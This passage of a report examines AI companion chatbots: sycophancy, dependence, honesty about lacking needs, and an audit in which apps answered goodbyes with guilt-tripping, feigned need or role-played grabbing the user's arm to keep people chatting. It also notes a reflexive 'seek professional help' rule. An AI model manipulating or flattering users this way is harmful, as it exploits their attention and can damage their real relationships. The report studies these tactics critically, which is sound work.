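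A companion model is less promising for a user who needs practice at handling conflict. Shih (2026), in *From Human Love to Artificial Intimacy*, had people in Taiwan talk every day for a week to an AI romantic partner with one of four styles of handling conflict, and then staged a quarrel. Participants partly kept the habits they had in conflicts with people, but they put slightly less effort into resolving this one constructively. Shih calls this "script dilution". In interviews, participants often said that the partner was "just AI", and they treated its hurtful or tone-deaf replies as technical faults.

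This weakens the hope that arguing with a companion will prepare people for arguing with a spouse. A quarrel with Tom is hard because he may be hurt, may remember it next month, and may be right. If Maya can dismiss the companion's side as a software fault, she gets no practice at handling these difficulties.

The study is only weak evidence against friction, though. It was an exploratory master's thesis with one staged quarrel, and the participants had known their AI partner for only a week. People might also put less effort into a quarrel with a human they had known for a week. A staged quarrel is also different from honest feedback. A user who dismisses an AI's bad temper might still take it seriously when it points out that she never asks about Tom's day.

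Low stakes can also help a beginner, as they may have helped the autistic adults who practised with Noora. Those adults came to learn, which may matter more than how realistic the conversation felt.

### Practice for human relationships

Linthicum and researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon argue that companions should be practice grounds for human connection, not replacements for it. This was a central theme of their September 2026 report on a workshop held at Stanford in November 2025. Participants came from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and several universities and charities.

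Anthropic co-organized the workshop, and two of the organizers, Evan Frondorf and Ryn Linthicum, work there. Linthicum also co-wrote Anthropic's study of personal guidance. So the report is not an independent assessment of the industry. But it calls for independent academic research and describes companions' overall effect on people as an open question, which is a fair reading of the trials.

The aim is easier to agree on than to achieve. A language app can test whether its users have learned any Spanish, but a companion can't easily find out whether Maya has become a better listener. Unless developers measure what happens in users' other relationships, "practice" could describe almost any conversation with a chatbot. Many users also aren't practising for anything. A widower of 80 who likes to chat about football in the evening may want company, and a companion that treats every conversation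 as a lesson would be tiresome.

### Patience that costs nothing

In the rewritten reply, the companion explains that listening is easy for it because it doesn't get tired and hasn't had a day of its own. This is meant to change how Maya compares it with Tom. If she considers that listening for ten minutes after work takes Tom effort, while the companion can listen for two hours without any, his attention may look more generous.

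This is reasonable in theory, since reminding a user how a companion differs from a husband should make her less likely to judge him by it. But researchers do not seem to have tested whether such a reminder changes how anyone rates a partner. Maya also already knows that her companion is a machine, and she may accept that its patience takes no effort and still prefer it.

The argument against the opposite behaviour, pretending to have needs, is stronger. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes Julian De Freitas's argument that companions seem to need care as well as give it, so users can come to feel responsible for a program's feelings. A user who feels guilty about leaving a chatbot alone for the weekend carries a burden that benefits, at most, the company that sells the app.

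This pretence may have one attraction if Ruo-Ning Li is right that people need to give support as well as receive it. Robert Mahari, who has studied ChatGPT conversations, made a related point in Mashable's *Everything you need to know about AI companions* (2025), describing a relationship with an AI as one "that consists only of receiving". A companion that acted needy might make a lonely user feel useful, but only because she falsely believed that it needed her. She would also be giving a program kindness that could have benefited a neighbour.

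Honesty may reduce closeness somewhat, since the 11- to 15-year-olds in Kim and colleagues' study felt less close to the chatbot that explained it had no feelings. The wording also matters, because "I don't get tired" is a plain fact about software, while "I feel nothing" is a claim about consciousness that philosophers still dispute. Maya can be fair to Tom without settling that question.

### Pointing users towards other people

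The rewritten reply asks whether Tom knows what Maya wants and offers to help her tell him. Of the five suggestions, this one most directly addresses the risk that talking to a companion replaces talking to people.

OpenAI gives an example of a user who is thinking of not talking to friends anymore because they never understand. It recommends a reply in which the model sympathizes, suggests that friends who don't understand at first may still care, and asks whether the user has told them how it feels. It forbids one in which the model agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on "what you already have here with me".

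Encouraging users to contact other people could plausibly reduce their loneliness, because texting another student did so in Li's trial and texting a chatbot did not. But that trial gave students a person to text, while a companion can only suggest contacting someone, and users may ignore the suggestion. The trials of companions have not compared a chatbot that gives this encouragement with an equally warm one that doesn't.

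Suggesting that a user seek support from someone else can also go wrong if the model does it automatically. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants its model to have, discusses a rule that Claude always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. It warns that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. For example, a user who has just said that her sister died and her friends have stopped calling doesn't need to be asked whether she has considered reaching out to someone.

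If Tom were violent, encouraging Maya to tell him what she wants could put her at risk, and it would be better for her to turn to a friend or a helpline. A model that has heard only one side should be as careful about urging a reconciliation as about urging a break-up.

### How companions respond to a goodbye

The evidence on goodbyes is the most direct, because researchers have both checked what apps do and tested the effect on users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) argue that an app has most reason to apply pressure when a user says goodbye. They found that users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, but much more often in long ones, so this pressure falls mainly on the most engaged users.

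The researchers tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times per app, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Carried adverts | Sold premium extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
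| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. A language model wrote the goodbyes, though the paper's summary describes them as "real", and each came after only four exchanges. The category of manipulative replies is also broad, and about a third of them suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. Replies about physically holding the user back were rarer, at about 5% of all replies on the five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, and a user who has chosen a possessive character may take such a reply as part of the story. These replies are harder to excuse on Replika, which offers a single supportive companion.

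To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered in one of six ways, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A warm goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
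| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than a warm goodbye did. The reported increase of up to 14 times sounds dramatic because hardly anyone replied to the warm goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. The comparison also favours the tactics a little, since the warm goodbye left nothing to answer. An innocent question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might also have kept people talking.

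The reasons people stayed are more worrying than the time they lost. Curiosity explained much of the effect when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger contributed to the number of messages people sent. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Guilt did not explain the effect either, but participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might feel much guiltier.

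This is the easiest of the five changes to justify, because a warm goodbye doesn't deprive users of anything they want or require the model to judge whether Tom is a good husband.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models should not make users dependent, but their approaches differ. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues rely mainly on the model's judgement. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and they accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. They also call paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, so Claude is supposed to care about a user's marriage without lecturing the user about it.

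OpenAI has a firmer rule. Its models may not take part in any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful relationships with people, and neither users nor the companies that build apps on its models can switch this rule off. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes avoiding sycophancy as an adjustable default, and the two positions may conflict. If the three-week trial is right, sycophancy itself makes human company slightly less satisfying, so a user who asks for a more flattering model may get the effect that the firmer rule forbids. OpenAI couldn't detect this by reading single replies, because each might look harmless.

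Neither document shows how models behave in practice. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always match their description, and a 25% rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations falls well short of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its specification. The company has reported progress on emotional reliance, which it defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's own tests and clinicians' reviews found that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the number of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. A month later, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reported that the company had made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational, and warned that this could be risky for isolated users. These changes are compatible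 if the model became friendlier without inviting a bond, but in the British trials both traits increased together.

The companion apps Replika and Nomi advertise the bond that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to limit. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) quotes Replika's slogan, "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi's, "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". Replika's replies to goodbyes were at least consistent with its slogan, since a companion that cares might well object when its user leaves. The audit did not cover ChatGPT or Claude, so it can't show whether general assistants do better.

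### May adults choose a flatterer?

Many people like an agreeable companion, including the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot, and it isn't obvious that a company should overrule them. Adults are free to read horoscopes and to have friends who aren't frank with them.

OpenAI met this objection when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o. Users revolted, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users still used GPT-4o daily, but that is hundreds of thousands of people. Taking away a companion that someone relies on can itself do harm. De Freitas argues that attachment is more likely to become unhealthy when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update. This is a good reason to change a companion's character gradually and to warn users first.

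According to Linthicum's report, participants in the Stanford workshop also disagreed about how far companies should restrict adults' erotic role-play, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

The argument from choice is weaker for sycophancy than for romance. Someone who sets up a romantic companion knows what she is getting. But people often can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, and if Maya thinks her adviser is fair, she has hardly chosen a biased one. The choice also affects Tom, who may lose his marriage partly because of advice from a program that never heard his side.

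A sensible compromise is to make honesty the default and let adults knowingly change it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly recommends that legislation combine protective defaults with options that suit users' preferences. For instance, a companion could offer a "take my side" setting. Users who switched it on would know that the praise might not be honest, and someone who needed encouragement before an interview could still get it.

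Another objection is that a companion that challenges its users might drive away those who most need support. People worry less about being judged by an AI than by a person, and a companion that kept questioning them could lose this advantage. A depressed man who finally admits that he has quarrelled with his brother may close the app if it first asks what he did wrong.

In the three-week study, people with the challenging chatbot were about as likely to finish as people with the sycophantic one, which offers some reassurance. But the researchers paid them to take part, and most were probably not in a crisis. Until there is better evidence, developers would do well to have companions comfort people first and raise doubts later, and not raise doubts at all when someone is in danger.

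Companions could also adapt to each user's risk. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that hopes to detect when an attachment is becoming unhealthy, then alert the user or change how the chatbot replies. Most users' companions would stay the same. But the team is learning the warning signs partly from court cases about alleged harm, and the same signs may be common among users who are not harmed. A detector would also have to monitor people's most private conversations.

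### Who would pay for restraint?

A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a reason not to make any of these changes. Muldoon and Parke use the term "engagement-wellbeing paradox" for this conflict, in which the company can profit when users who want to be less lonely stay lonely. Perry writes, in a commentary quoted by Neuroscience News, that solutions are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives".

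The goodbye audit only partly supports this argument. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no extras and produced no manipulative replies. But it is one app and differs from the others in many ways. Among the five apps that did sell extras, adverts don't predict manipulation well, since Chai carried them and had the lowest rate of manipulative replies. Some of the manipulation may have come from the characters or the training data without anyone at the companies planning it.

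Manipulation can also be bad for business. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot seemed needy or coercive. The British trials also found that people liked a moderately friendly model better than a very friendly one. So a company that plans for the long term has some reason to let users leave without pressuring them. It has less reason to make its chatbot less agreeable, because users like agreement and often don't notice it.

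Laws could change these incentives, but the first American laws on companions mostly deal with other problems. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires such a procedure, and break reminders for users the company knows are children. As enacted, neither law limits sycophancy or regulates how a companion responds to a goodbye. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an extra 80 seconds of conversation would probably not count as that. Rules that China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 address the design of companions more directly. They would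 bar companies from designing companions to replace social interaction and from obstructing users who want to leave.

A ban on obstructing goodbyes would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could repeat De Freitas's audit in an afternoon. Sycophancy is harder to regulate. Cheng and colleagues want companies to test models for it before release, according to Scientific American, and such tests could catch a model that approves of forging a manager's signature. They would be less useful for judging a model's response to Maya's complaint about Tom, because the inspector, like the model, wouldn't know who was right.
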